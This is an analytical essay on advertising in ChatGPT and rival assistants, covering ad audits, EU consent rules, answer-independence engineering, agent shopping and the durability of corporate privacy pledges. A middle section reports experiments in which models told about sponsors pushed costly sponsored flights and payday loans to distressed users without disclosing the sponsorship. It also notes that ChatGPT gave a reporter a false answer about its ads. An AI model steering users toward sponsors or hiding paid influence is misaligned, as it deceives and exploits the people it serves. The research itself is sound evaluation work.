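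Search Engine Journal explains why the last two figures are not evidence that OpenAI broke its rules. SE Ranking chose commercial prompts, so its healthcare figure covers people shopping for something health-related, not people describing an illness. Many of the news and politics prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the biggest advertiser in that category was a direct-mail company. SE Ranking did not publish its list of prompts, so nobody else can check whether any of them should have been free of ads under those rules.

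The healthcare rate of 28.69% is inconsistent with the January rule, under which ads were "not eligible to appear near" health. It is therefore good evidence that the April change had practical effects, though it can't show that OpenAI violated the new policy.

SE Ranking also benefits from high numbers, because they make ad tracking seem worth buying, and its report ends by directing readers to its product. That is no reason to suspect it of miscounting, but its figure of a quarter covers only commercial prompts, and most conversations are less useful to advertisers.

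The company's comparison with Google is even looser. It found ads on only 2.64% of healthcare searches in Google's AI Mode, less than a tenth of ChatGPT's rate. But it had collected the Google data 23 days earlier with a different set of searches, picked because they trigger ads in Google's ordinary results. The Google healthcare figure is also based on only 91 ads.

SE Ranking compared each ad with the prompt that produced it and with randomly chosen prompts. It found that 14.35% of ads were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one, ranging from 2.6% for pets to 54.2% for news and politics. OpenAI might have chosen some of these ads using information other than the prompt. A simpler explanation is that few advertisers wanted to appear beside news, so the system showed whatever ads it had. Either way, a user who sees an irrelevant ad can't work out why it appeared.

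Other counts suggest that ads are becoming more common, but they don't show by how much. Evertune, which also sells services to brands, ran more than 401,000 prompts between 21 May and 8 June and found an ad in one response in eight. The two companies used different prompts, so their figures don't show that ads doubled by late July. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ads were also becoming more common in retail conversations among Americans using ChatGPT on a desktop computer.

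In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August, academic researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa examined who sees the ads. They ran a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create simulated users and record what a system shows each one. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used 91 such accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that consumer goods dominated. Three of the four later presented the analysis to a policy audience in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

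The finding about income is important because people who can pay for Plus already avoid ads, while those who can't are left with Free or Go, which have ads. If OpenAI's system also shows more ads to the poorer people on these plans, it burdens the same group twice. OpenAI could answer that poorer people also gain the most from free access. That is a reasonable defense of putting ads only on the cheaper plans, but it doesn't justify showing poorer users more ads than others on the same plan, since everyone on the Free plan gets the same product.

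The audit can't show whether anybody intended this. Advertisers of cheap household goods might bid more for conversations that suggest a tight budget, and the auction would then show their ads in those conversations. The simulated accounts are also a small and artificial sample, and the audit covered an early version of a system that OpenAI has changed many times since. Repeating the audit with the same method every few months would be more useful than doing a larger one once.

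### Why Europeans are asked first

OpenAI emailed its European users about ads on 15 August, and the ads reached 31 European countries later that month. Help Net Security reported at the time that OpenAI asks these users to opt in before it personalises their ads, and that the ads stay contextual for anyone who declines. American users have to find the setting and turn personalisation off.

OpenAI also wrote on 31 August that its ad system may use context from a user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings.

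European data-protection law is the most likely reason for the difference. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Possible bases include the user's consent, the need to use the data to carry out a contract with the user, and a legitimate interest of the company that outweighs the user's interests. Companies prefer the last two because neither requires them to ask the user for permission.

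In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made these alternatives to consent much harder to use for personalised ads. The case concerned Meta, which had combined people's data from its own services and other websites. The court held that personalised ads, however useful, were not essential to a social network, and that Meta's interest in funding its service with them did not override the interests of users who had not consented. A chatbot company that personalised ads from stored conversations would face the same objection, because a chatbot can answer questions without using past conversations to choose ads.

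Consent under the GDPR has to be an active choice, so a setting switched on in advance does not count. The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, all of which people discuss with ChatGPT. Contextual ads also involve personal data, but they are easier to defend because they use less information and build no lasting profile.

The two systems probably differ a lot in practice, because most people leave settings as they find them. An American who never opens the menu gets personalised ads, while a European who ignores the question doesn't.

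### Meta's earlier use of AI chats

Meta began using AI conversations for advertising before ChatGPT carried any ads. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads and other content on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Somebody who chatted about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

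Meta started notifying users on 7 October, about ten weeks before the change took effect. Users could opt out of this use only by not talking to Meta's AI, although they could still adjust their general ad settings. Meta gave better notice than OpenAI did of its April policy change, but it gave users less choice.

At launch, Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which all have strict rules on personal data. OpenAI later asked users in those places for consent. In December 2025 the European Commission said that Meta had committed to letting EU users choose, from January 2026, between fully personalised ads and ads based on less of their data. This commitment covered Meta's ads in general, not only those informed by AI chats.

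Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics, ethnic origin or union membership to choose ads. OpenAI's placement policy mainly limits where an ad can appear. Keeping ads out of a conversation about chest pain would not by itself stop a company from using that conversation to choose an ad for a chat about holidays the next day. Meta's rule is the better model on this point, if Meta keeps to it, because it limits which information is used wherever the ad appears.

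In another respect, Meta's practice departs further from users' expectations than ads in ChatGPT do, because Meta uses what people tell an assistant to decide what they see in a different app, among posts from their friends. ChatGPT's ads appear in the product where the person typed. But few Facebook users can be surprised that Meta sells advertising, whereas ChatGPT had no ads for more than three years, and people told it a great deal in that time.

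### Function creep or an announced change of business

The introduction of ads in ChatGPT does not fit Koops's definition of function creep, which requires a transformation that people fail to notice in time to argue about it. People argued about the ads immediately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called the change "a major shift for the company" on the day of the announcement. Rivals mocked the ads on television, and a researcher publicly resigned over them. OpenAI labels the ads, and in June its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told reporters, "We are clearly in the advertising business now", according to Digital Applied (2026).

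In February, OpenAI also wrote that it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. On this view, the later steps only carried out a public plan, and someone who objects to them is objecting to advertising as such.

Battelle (2026), who had watched Google and Facebook begin with equally modest ads, drew the opposite conclusion from the same sentence. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* argued that OpenAI had left itself a large loophole. A general warning that things will change can cover almost any change, so it gives nobody a chance to discuss a particular one. Crisis Text Line's 50-paragraph disclosure had a similar weakness, since it gave people the information without making them aware of it.

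The case that this is function creep is stronger if we compare November with January instead of October. In January OpenAI described ads based on the current conversation, shown only to logged-in adults in one country and not near health topics. By November it could also use stored chats, customer lists and reports of purchases, and it accepted some ads for supplements, loans and lawyers. It had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Few users would have learned of the later steps, because OpenAI announced them mostly in posts for marketers and on a policy page that advertisers have more reason to read.

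Each reading fits a different part of this case. The decision to put ads in ChatGPT was an announced change of business, and calling it function creep would extend the term to any commercial decision that people dislike. The April change is much closer to function creep, because OpenAI presented it as added precision, it made health and money problems available to advertisers, and the old promise stayed on the announcement for months afterwards. The April change is also what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback.

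Purchase data is a harder case. Online shops have shared it with ad platforms for years, so OpenAI could say that it only adopted normal practice. But that practice was normal for search engines and social networks, which people had not been using the way they use ChatGPT. The change may have transformed what it means to confide in an assistant, even if it was routine for the advertising industry.

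Koops's definition of function creep depends on whether people have recognised a change, so using old chats to personalise ads can count as creep in the United States but not in Europe. A European whom OpenAI asks before doing this has a real chance to notice the second use and refuse it. For Americans, it is on by default and was announced in a post that most people never saw.

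## Keeping advertising out of answers and purchases

When OpenAI uses a conversation to choose an ad, information passes from the chat to the advertising system. OpenAI promises "answer independence", which means that nothing should pass back to the chat. The company described the engineering behind this promise in October 2026. The design should stop an advertiser from paying to influence a particular reply, but money can also affect a chatbot through its training, its features and the layout of its screen.

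### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's *Engineering* blog published the description on 21 October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises it. When someone asks for a mattress that suits a bad back, one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, such as "mattress for back pain", and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the conversation's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can quickly find ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's.

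A separate language model, trained by OpenAI for this job, then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model considers several turns of the conversation. Other software checks whether each ad is eligible and relevant, removes duplicates, and keeps campaigns from overspending.

The second-price auction, not this model, picks the winner and sets the price. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Suppose a mattress maker bids $3 and its ad scores 0.9 for relevance, while a furniture chain bids $5 and scores 0.4. In a standard auction of this kind, the software multiplies each bid by its score, so the mattress maker wins by 2.70 to 2.00. It pays just enough per click to stay ahead, which is 2.00 divided by 0.9, or about $2.22. OpenAI's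 exact formula may differ.

A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the reply. The reply does not wait for any of this, so the user still gets an answer if the ad service is slow or fails.

If this description is accurate, the mattress maker can't get a more favorable mention in the reply by raising its bid, because the advertising services, models and code are separate from those that produce the answer. Asad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, has also said that the answering model has no information about which ad is on the screen, according to an interview summary on Stellar Moments.

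The same summary describes one deliberate exception, a button that lets users ask ChatGPT about an ad. Pressing it works like pasting in a link. The advertiser's material can then shape the answer, but only because the user asked about the ad.

### What the separation leaves open

Companies train new models partly on how people respond to the current ones, and ads can change those responses. Suppose ChatGPT could answer the mattress question either by comparing five mattresses or by explaining that the old one is probably fine and suggesting some stretches. The comparison leads to more questions and perhaps a click on an ad, while the other answer ends the shopping. If OpenAI rewarded longer conversations, or released whichever version earned more from ads in an A/B test, later models would recommend shopping more often, even to people who never see ads. This could happen even if the advertising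 system remained completely separate.

OpenAI has much of the data this would take. Feedbagel's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* describes encrypted tokens that connect clicks on ChatGPT ads to the products people later view on a shop's website. But having the data isn't evidence that OpenAI trains its assistant on it. Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken literally, the statement covers training as well as individual replies, but outsiders can't check it.

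Ad income can also influence which topics a company works on. A company might assign fifty engineers to shopping answers and two to answers about tenants' rights, because only the shopping answers attract advertisers. Every answer could be honest, but the product would still become more useful for buying things than for dealing with a landlord. Google's search and ads executives came to share a goal for shopping searches in a similar way.

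When an interviewer asked whether the separation might weaken as the ad business grew, Awan replied that OpenAI's products depend on trust and that it has several sources of revenue. That argument is reasonable while ads bring in about 6% of revenue, but it will get weaker if advertising grows as fast as OpenAI has told investors to expect.

Page design can make ads more influential without changing a word of the answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer in each of 258 conversations. People compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and made 18,576 judgements, including how noticeable the ad was and which version they preferred. They tended to like a version less when its ad was easier to notice. Labelling the ads shifted their preference towards placements nearer the end of the answer.

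OpenAI's labelled ads below the reply are therefore close to what these people wanted. But advertisers pay to be noticed, so the company has a reason to try other designs. In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI representative told the newsletter aiadeconomy that the company wanted ads to be "very native". Native ads resemble the content around them. In August, OpenAI also promised in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

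In April, The Next Web (2026) reported on a planned format in which the ad is itself a conversation, which is how OpenAI's Sponsored Agents work. The more an ad looks and behaves like ChatGPT, the harder it is to tell where the independent answer stops.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

Separating the two systems is worthwhile because language models readily follow commercial instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel-booking site. The models' standing instructions described a sponsorship agreement between the site and three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Most models recommended the sponsored flight, and they did so more often when the user seemed rich (64.1% of trials) than poor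 (48.6%).

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. In two others, the instructions told a general assistant to promote its sponsors. In one, the user needed help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself, and the sponsors were study tools. In the other, the user was in financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest.

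Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated all four experiments in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models from the original study. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, compared with 400 in the original.

| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 61% | 45% |
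| Brought up the sponsored flight when the user had chosen another | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when it brought up that flight | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Promoted a study tool during the maths problem | 68% | 58% | 4% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in distress | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The reproduction supports the main finding, but the exact rates are uncertain. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the original results imply about 71%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. The rate of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies was also 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model graded them. In the team's first attempt, the rate was only 4.7% because the grading model kept running out of space before it gave a verdict.

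The payday-loan figures come from a keyword search that counts any mention of a "payday loan" as promotion, even in a reply that warns against one. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and concluded that fewer than 2% of the results were wrong in this way. Thirty replies are too few to establish a figure that precise, but the error would have to be very large for the reported payday-loan rates to be acceptable.

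GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently made sponsored recommendations mainly when the user seemed able to afford them, and did not seem to be optimising for the site's income. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. The model recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in about 90% when the user had $200,000.

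Users could defeat the instruction by asking first for a neutral table of the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. This cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues think this strongly supports teaching people how to question chatbots. But the request also tells the model to choose by price, which nearly determines the answer. The same approach would be less helpful to someone who wants the best mattress and doesn't know how to judge one.

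These experiments show that a company would not have to retrain its assistant to make it favour sponsors. A few sentences in the standing instructions, which users normally don't see, could be enough. The experiments do not show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers, because the researchers told the models about the sponsors, which OpenAI says it does not do, and both OpenAI models are old.

### Ads hidden in the answer

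In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied how people react when a chatbot puts ads in its answers. They asked 179 people to complete everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that slipped undisclosed ads into its answers, and one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the advertising chatbot would recommend a particular calorie-counting app. None of the participants knew the experiment was about advertising.

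About half of the people who received labelled ads said they had not noticed any advertising. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but found ads manipulative and less trustworthy once they knew about them. Two of the researchers, Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, write in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* that the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. Some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

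With about 60 people per chatbot, the study can't provide precise estimates, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. The researchers' chatbot also wove ads into its prose, whereas ChatGPT shows them separately, so the half of participants who missed the labels might well notice a box below the answer. The study is more informative about what would happen if that separation failed. User satisfaction would be a poor way to detect such a failure, because people can prefer an answer that contains an ad they haven't recognised.

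### The same questions with ads on and off

Asking ChatGPT about its ads doesn't work as a test. It gave a false answer to a reporter who tried, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, and a model can't report on ads it can't see. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) says the audit by Lurie and colleagues found the ads below the reply and separate from its text. Checking whether the ads change the text itself takes an experiment.

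OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off in exchange for a lower message limit, so researchers can compare accounts with and without ads on the same plan. This is better than comparing Free with a paid plan, which may use a different model. Researchers could open 40 Free accounts, turn memory off in all of them, and turn ads off in 20 chosen at random. They would ask the same 100 shopping questions from each account over the same days, using a new chat for each question and staying under the lower message limit. This would produce 2,000 answers with ads on and 2,000 with ads off.

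Before starting, the researchers would list the brands that advertise in ChatGPT and similar brands that don't. They would then count how often each group appears in the answers, ignoring the ads themselves. Suppose advertised brands appear in 500 of 2,000 answers with ads off (25%) and 560 of 2,000 with ads on (28%). The difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so chance would not easily explain it. With only 200 answers on each side, the margin would be nearly 9 points, and chance could easily explain the same difference.

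That margin assumes the answers are independent. Twenty answers to the same question will resemble one another, so the researchers should also compare the results question by question. They can also check the brands that don't advertise. If those brands rose from 25% to 28% too, the accounts with ads were probably just getting longer lists of brands. If they stayed at 25%, the ads are a much more likely cause.

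Readers who don't know which account produced an answer should record which brand it names first, which one it recommends, and what faults it mentions. Counting brand names isn't enough, because an answer can mention a brand in order to warn against it. Language models would do this more cheaply than human readers, but they are not yet reliable enough. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its judgements.

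Qiu and Mei point out that commercial influence can also work through framing. A reply about back pain that discusses firmness at length may favour a company known for firm mattresses without naming it. The same reply might leave out exercise. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the advice as well as the brands, which would require far more human judgement.

If the test found no difference, it would rule out a large effect of live ads on those questions, but not a change to the model that all the accounts share. To look for such a change, researchers could ask the same questions every month and see whether brands appear more often after they begin advertising, compared with brands that never advertise. This is weaker evidence, because a company that starts a big campaign may also get more press coverage, which would make it more prominent in answers even without any bias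 toward advertisers.

A full check needs OpenAI's cooperation. An auditor would have to see which signals the company trains on, whether any come from ads, and which results it used to choose between model versions. The company could also show no ads to a random group of users for months, then train one model on their conversations and another on the conversations of users who saw ads. The auditor could then compare the two models.

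OpenAI already does similar work for advertisers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it is exploring experiments that compare regions to find out whether ads cause extra sales. It is also developing pilots with outside firms DoubleVerify and IAS to assess whether ads appear in conversations that suit the brand. Since OpenAI is prepared to help advertisers get the evidence they want before spending money, users could reasonably ask for an outside check on the answers.

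### When the assistant does the buying

People can ignore a biased recommendation, but they lose that chance when an agent buys for them. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that users connect. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

Agents may also leave fewer places to show ads. In *Wait, Chat Is Dead?*, Battelle (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects a personal agent to replace the chat box, and asks what this means for OpenAI's advertising plans. If nobody is looking at the screen while the agent shops, a seller would rather pay to influence the agent's choice than to show an ad.

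Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a mattress for under $600. The agent searches through a shopping tool, and the tool's operator may put a paid result first. The company behind the agent could instruct it to prefer partner shops, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, or could take a commission at checkout. The agent then reports what it bought, but may not mention any of these payments.

OpenAI's promise of answer independence does not mention purchases. Its promise to keep some subscriptions free of ads does not obviously exclude commissions, which Sam Altman once preferred to ads. Qiu and Mei report that Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, and that Anthropic rules out unsolicited product placements in Claude. In May 2026, before Muse launched, Meta's official documents did not disclose whether companies could pay to appear or rank higher in its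 assistant's replies.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often ads already reach agents through their tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect to outside services such as flight search. In November 2026 the researchers examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). When they sent harmless test queries, 226 services returned ads.

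This kind of advertising is still rare, though the count leaves out services that require a login. It is also poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers checked, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many services returned different ads when a query showed an intention to buy, but none changed its disclosures to match.

Most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify came from the services' own operators, mainly as affiliate links, which pay the operator if someone buys. The operator therefore gains more if the agent chooses a product that pays commission, but an affiliate link doesn't prove that the operator changed the ranking, since the operator could add one to whatever product would have come first. The researchers also found 173 advertising networks aimed at agents and chatbots, so sellers have many ways to expand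 this market.

Advertising labels affect AI agents as well as people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made an agent less likely to choose a product. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports that this effect weakened when the agent was told in its instructions that it worked for a booking platform. Sellers therefore have a reason to leave out an honest label, since it can lose them a sale.

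To make ad labels harder to lose, Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid result carry a standard note with the advertiser's identity, the reason the product appears and the link's destination. The user's app could then show the note directly, whatever the agent wrote. The notes would help only if operators filled them in truthfully, though outsiders could check some of them against the links.

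The neutral table that worked well in the flight experiment would protect users less here. In that experiment, the cheaper flight was always one of the two options the model could see. If a shopping tool returned only products whose sellers paid its operator a commission, the agent could compare them fairly and still miss the cheaper mattress.

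## Promises, reviews and laws as boundaries

Often only a company's own promise stops it from taking commissions on what its agent buys. How well such a limit protects users depends on who can remove it. A company can rewrite its own policies whenever it likes, but it needs a regulator's consent to drop a binding commitment it made to that regulator, and only legislators can remove a limit set by law.

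Internal reviews are the weakest boundaries, because managers who want to launch a product can usually overrule the reviewers, as OpenAI's managers did with the April 2025 update. A public promise is somewhat stronger, since breaking it can embarrass the company.

### Promises a company can drop by itself

In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick, an advertising network that recorded which websites people visited and used the records to choose ads. DoubleClick's records identified browsers but didn't name the people using them. Google had the names of its Gmail users, so it could have combined the two sets of records into a history of what a named person read, bought and wrote.

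Google's privacy policy stated that DoubleClick would target ads using only information that did not identify people, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. DoubleClick had bought a data broker that held names and addresses in 1999, but sold it at a loss after a public outcry and an FTC investigation. American and European regulators approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick without requiring it to keep identifying information out of ad targeting, so Google remained free to end that restriction.

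Google ended this separation in the summer of 2016, after about nine years. It crossed out the promise in its privacy policy and wrote that browsing records "may be" combined with information from Gmail and its other services. It asked existing users to opt in, under headings such as "Some new features for your Google account", and switched the combination on by default for new accounts. Wired and The New York Times described the change as giving users new controls, and it attracted little criticism until ProPublica reported on it that October. Trade publications then covered it, including eWeek, where *Google Now Combining Browsing Data With Personally Identifiable Info* (Vijayan, 2016) called the abandoned policy "long-standing".

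Google said that it was adapting to smartphones, since people now used several devices, and that the change was "100% optional". This is a fair defence of how it treated existing users, who had joined under the old promise and were asked before Google dropped it. But someone who opened an account in 2017 was never asked, and each year more of Google's users were in that position. Google also had a commercial reason to change. Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would track its users by name across other websites, so by keeping its promise Google was giving up a kind of precision in ad targeting that its main rival could sell.

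WhatsApp's separation from Facebook lasted only two and a half years. When Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy the messaging service for $19 billion in February 2014, WhatsApp told users that it would operate independently and that "nothing" would change for them, according to Legally India's *WhatsApp Backtracks on Privacy*. In August 2016 it announced that it would share phone numbers and other account details with Facebook, partly to make ads more relevant. Users had 30 days to opt out (sflc_admin, 2016, *The WhatsApp Privacy Saga (Part 1)*). In January 2021 WhatsApp told users in India that they had to accept data sharing to keep using the app.

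Several authorities penalised the companies, but slowly and mostly for something other than breaking the promise. In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission later found that this was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. It fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the review (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price and did not affect the approval of the deal or the data sharing.

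Ireland's data protection authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 for not telling people clearly enough how it used their data. In February 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp may challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in the decision, and sent the case back to a lower court (*WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). That court must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law (The Irish Times, *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, 2026).

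India's competition regulator came closest to restoring the original promise. In November 2024 it found that WhatsApp had abused its dominant position, fined it 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million), and banned it for five years from sharing users' data with Meta for advertising. It also told WhatsApp to state a purpose for each category of data it collected. An appeal tribunal suspended the ban within months, fearing it could cause the "collapse of the business model", according to Moneylife's *NCLAT Sets Aside CCI Ban on WhatsApp-Meta Data Sharing for Advertising*. In November 2025 the tribunal cancelled the ban but kept the fine.

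The tribunal later restored the requirement to give users a choice. *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order* (Thyagarajan) reports that WhatsApp agreed to comply by 16 March 2026, while both sides' main appeals continued. Indian users were due to regain the choice five years after WhatsApp took it away. The tribunal's worry about the business model is understandable, but it also means that the longer a company depends on a second use of data, the harder it is for a regulator to end that use.

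### Anthropic's pledge and its owners

Anthropic made a similar promise in 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it said that users of its assistant, Claude, will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude will not include product placements users didn't ask for. When Qiu and Mei reviewed official documents in May 2026, Claude was the only major assistant they found with an explicit ad-free commitment. Several others, including Gemini and Grok, had no documented ads but no comparable promise either.

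Anthropic expects that even ads kept separate from an AI system's answers would create an incentive to maximise engagement, and says that such incentives tend to expand once they are part of revenue targets. This reasoning is close to the argument that revenue pressure changes a product's purpose.

This is a good case against ads, but it partly applies to subscriptions, which also depend on habitual use. The pledge also doesn't rule out all other income from shopping. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases for users and says that users, not advertisers, should initiate them. A commission on a purchase the user requested would be compatible with that rule.

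Anthropic can also withdraw the pledge. In its announcement, the company promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". That is honest, and better than deleting a sentence and presenting the change as a new feature.

A public offering could increase the pressure to sell ads. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale. According to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Outside investors who wanted ads could therefore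 complain or sell their shares, but couldn't outvote the founders.

This structure protects the pledge from new shareholders, but not from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. Google's founders also kept voting control after their company went public, and they ran an ad-funded search engine even though they had earlier warned about such search engines.

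Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission of developing AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. That protects directors legally if they turn down ad revenue, but it doesn't require them to. They could accept ads and argue, as OpenAI does, that ads bring AI to people who can't pay for it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake, not users, can sue to enforce the mission.

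For now, Anthropic has little need for ads. By Mowshowitz's reading, it is profitable and has $131 billion on hand, and most of its plans depend on businesses and subscribers. It has mocked ChatGPT's ads on television, so adopting ads would be embarrassing. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times what it has on hand, and its growth slowed in the third quarter. If growth stalled, it might be tempted to make money from free users. Outsiders can easily check that Claude shows no ads, but the pledge remains untested because keeping it has not yet cost the company much.

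### A commitment that needs a regulator's consent

Google made a stricter promise to win the European Commission's approval for buying Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. It promised not to use Fitbit users' health data for advertising, and completed the purchase in 2021. When the Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it considered whether Facebook might use WhatsApp data for ads, but saw no threat to competition and attached no conditions. Six years later, it feared that Fitbit's data would make Google's already huge advantage in personalised ads even harder for rivals to match.

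The Commission was protecting competition, not privacy. European Commission's *Commission clears acquisition of Fitbit by Google, subject to conditions* (2020) states that privacy concerns were outside the scope of merger control. The result nevertheless protects users in unusual detail. In the commitments attached to the European Commission's decision of 17 December 2020, Google agreed to keep the following out of all its present and future ad services:

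- measurements from Fitbit and Google wearables and scales, such as heart rate or weight
- health details that users type into the accompanying apps
- location data recorded during exercise
- anything Google derives from this information

The ban in the commitments would also apply if Google knowingly sent the data to another company in order to get it back for advertising.

Google has to store the data separately from anything its ad services can reach. It keeps a log of each employee who has access, with the reason for access and confirmation that the employee does not report to anyone in advertising. A monitoring trustee, paid by Google but approved by the Commission, audits these records twice a year. The trustee can inspect the company's books, premises and systems and question its staff, and the commitments require it to appoint a technical expert. The Commission gave the trustee role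 to ING, a Dutch bank, in January 2021, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*.

The ban on using the data for ads is a condition of the Commission's approval, so the approval of the whole purchase would lapse if Google broke it. Breaking the monitoring rules could lead to fines or to the Commission revoking its approval.

The commitments run until December 2030. During the final year, the Commission can extend the advertising ban by up to ten more years. Google can ask to be released earlier, but only in exceptional circumstances, and it has to keep its promise while the Commission considers the request.

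Google and Fitbit have since become much more closely integrated. Fitbit users had until 19 May 2026 to move their data to Google accounts, a deadline Google had postponed more than once, according to heise online's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again*. Once a user's health data moves out of a separate Fitbit account, keeping it away from the ad business depends more on the restricted store inside Google.

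The Fitbit app also became the Google Health app that month and gained a coach built on Google's Gemini models. Helgren (2026) wrote in *A new era for your wellness* that Google is still keeping its commitment not to use Fitbit health data for ads. That ban, written in 2020, before the coach existed, covers data that "measures and tracks" a person's body or wellness. A weight that someone types into the app clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a remark to the coach about a stressful divorce does.

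The binding version also covers only users in the European Economic Area and the UK. Americans have Google's broader public statement, but no trustee checks that Google follows it.

In *European Commission green lights Google and Fitbit merger*, Privacy International welcomed the commitments but argued that the Commission should not have allowed the purchase, because it would entrench Google's power. The objection is reasonable, since a ban on one use of data does not restrict other uses. Still, this ban is the best candidate for a boundary that has held. An advertising company has an obvious use for health data, an outside trustee can check what Google does, and no breach has become public. But the trustee's reports are confidential, so the public has to rely on Google's word and on the Commission to act if the trustee finds a problem. The commitment is also only six years old and has not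 yet lasted as long as Google's voluntary promise about DoubleClick.

A binding order is not always enough. Twitter was already under an FTC order when it used phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. That order barred the company from misleading people about how it protected their information. Google's commitments are more specific, naming the data, the forbidden use and where the data must be kept.

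### Purpose limitation in European law

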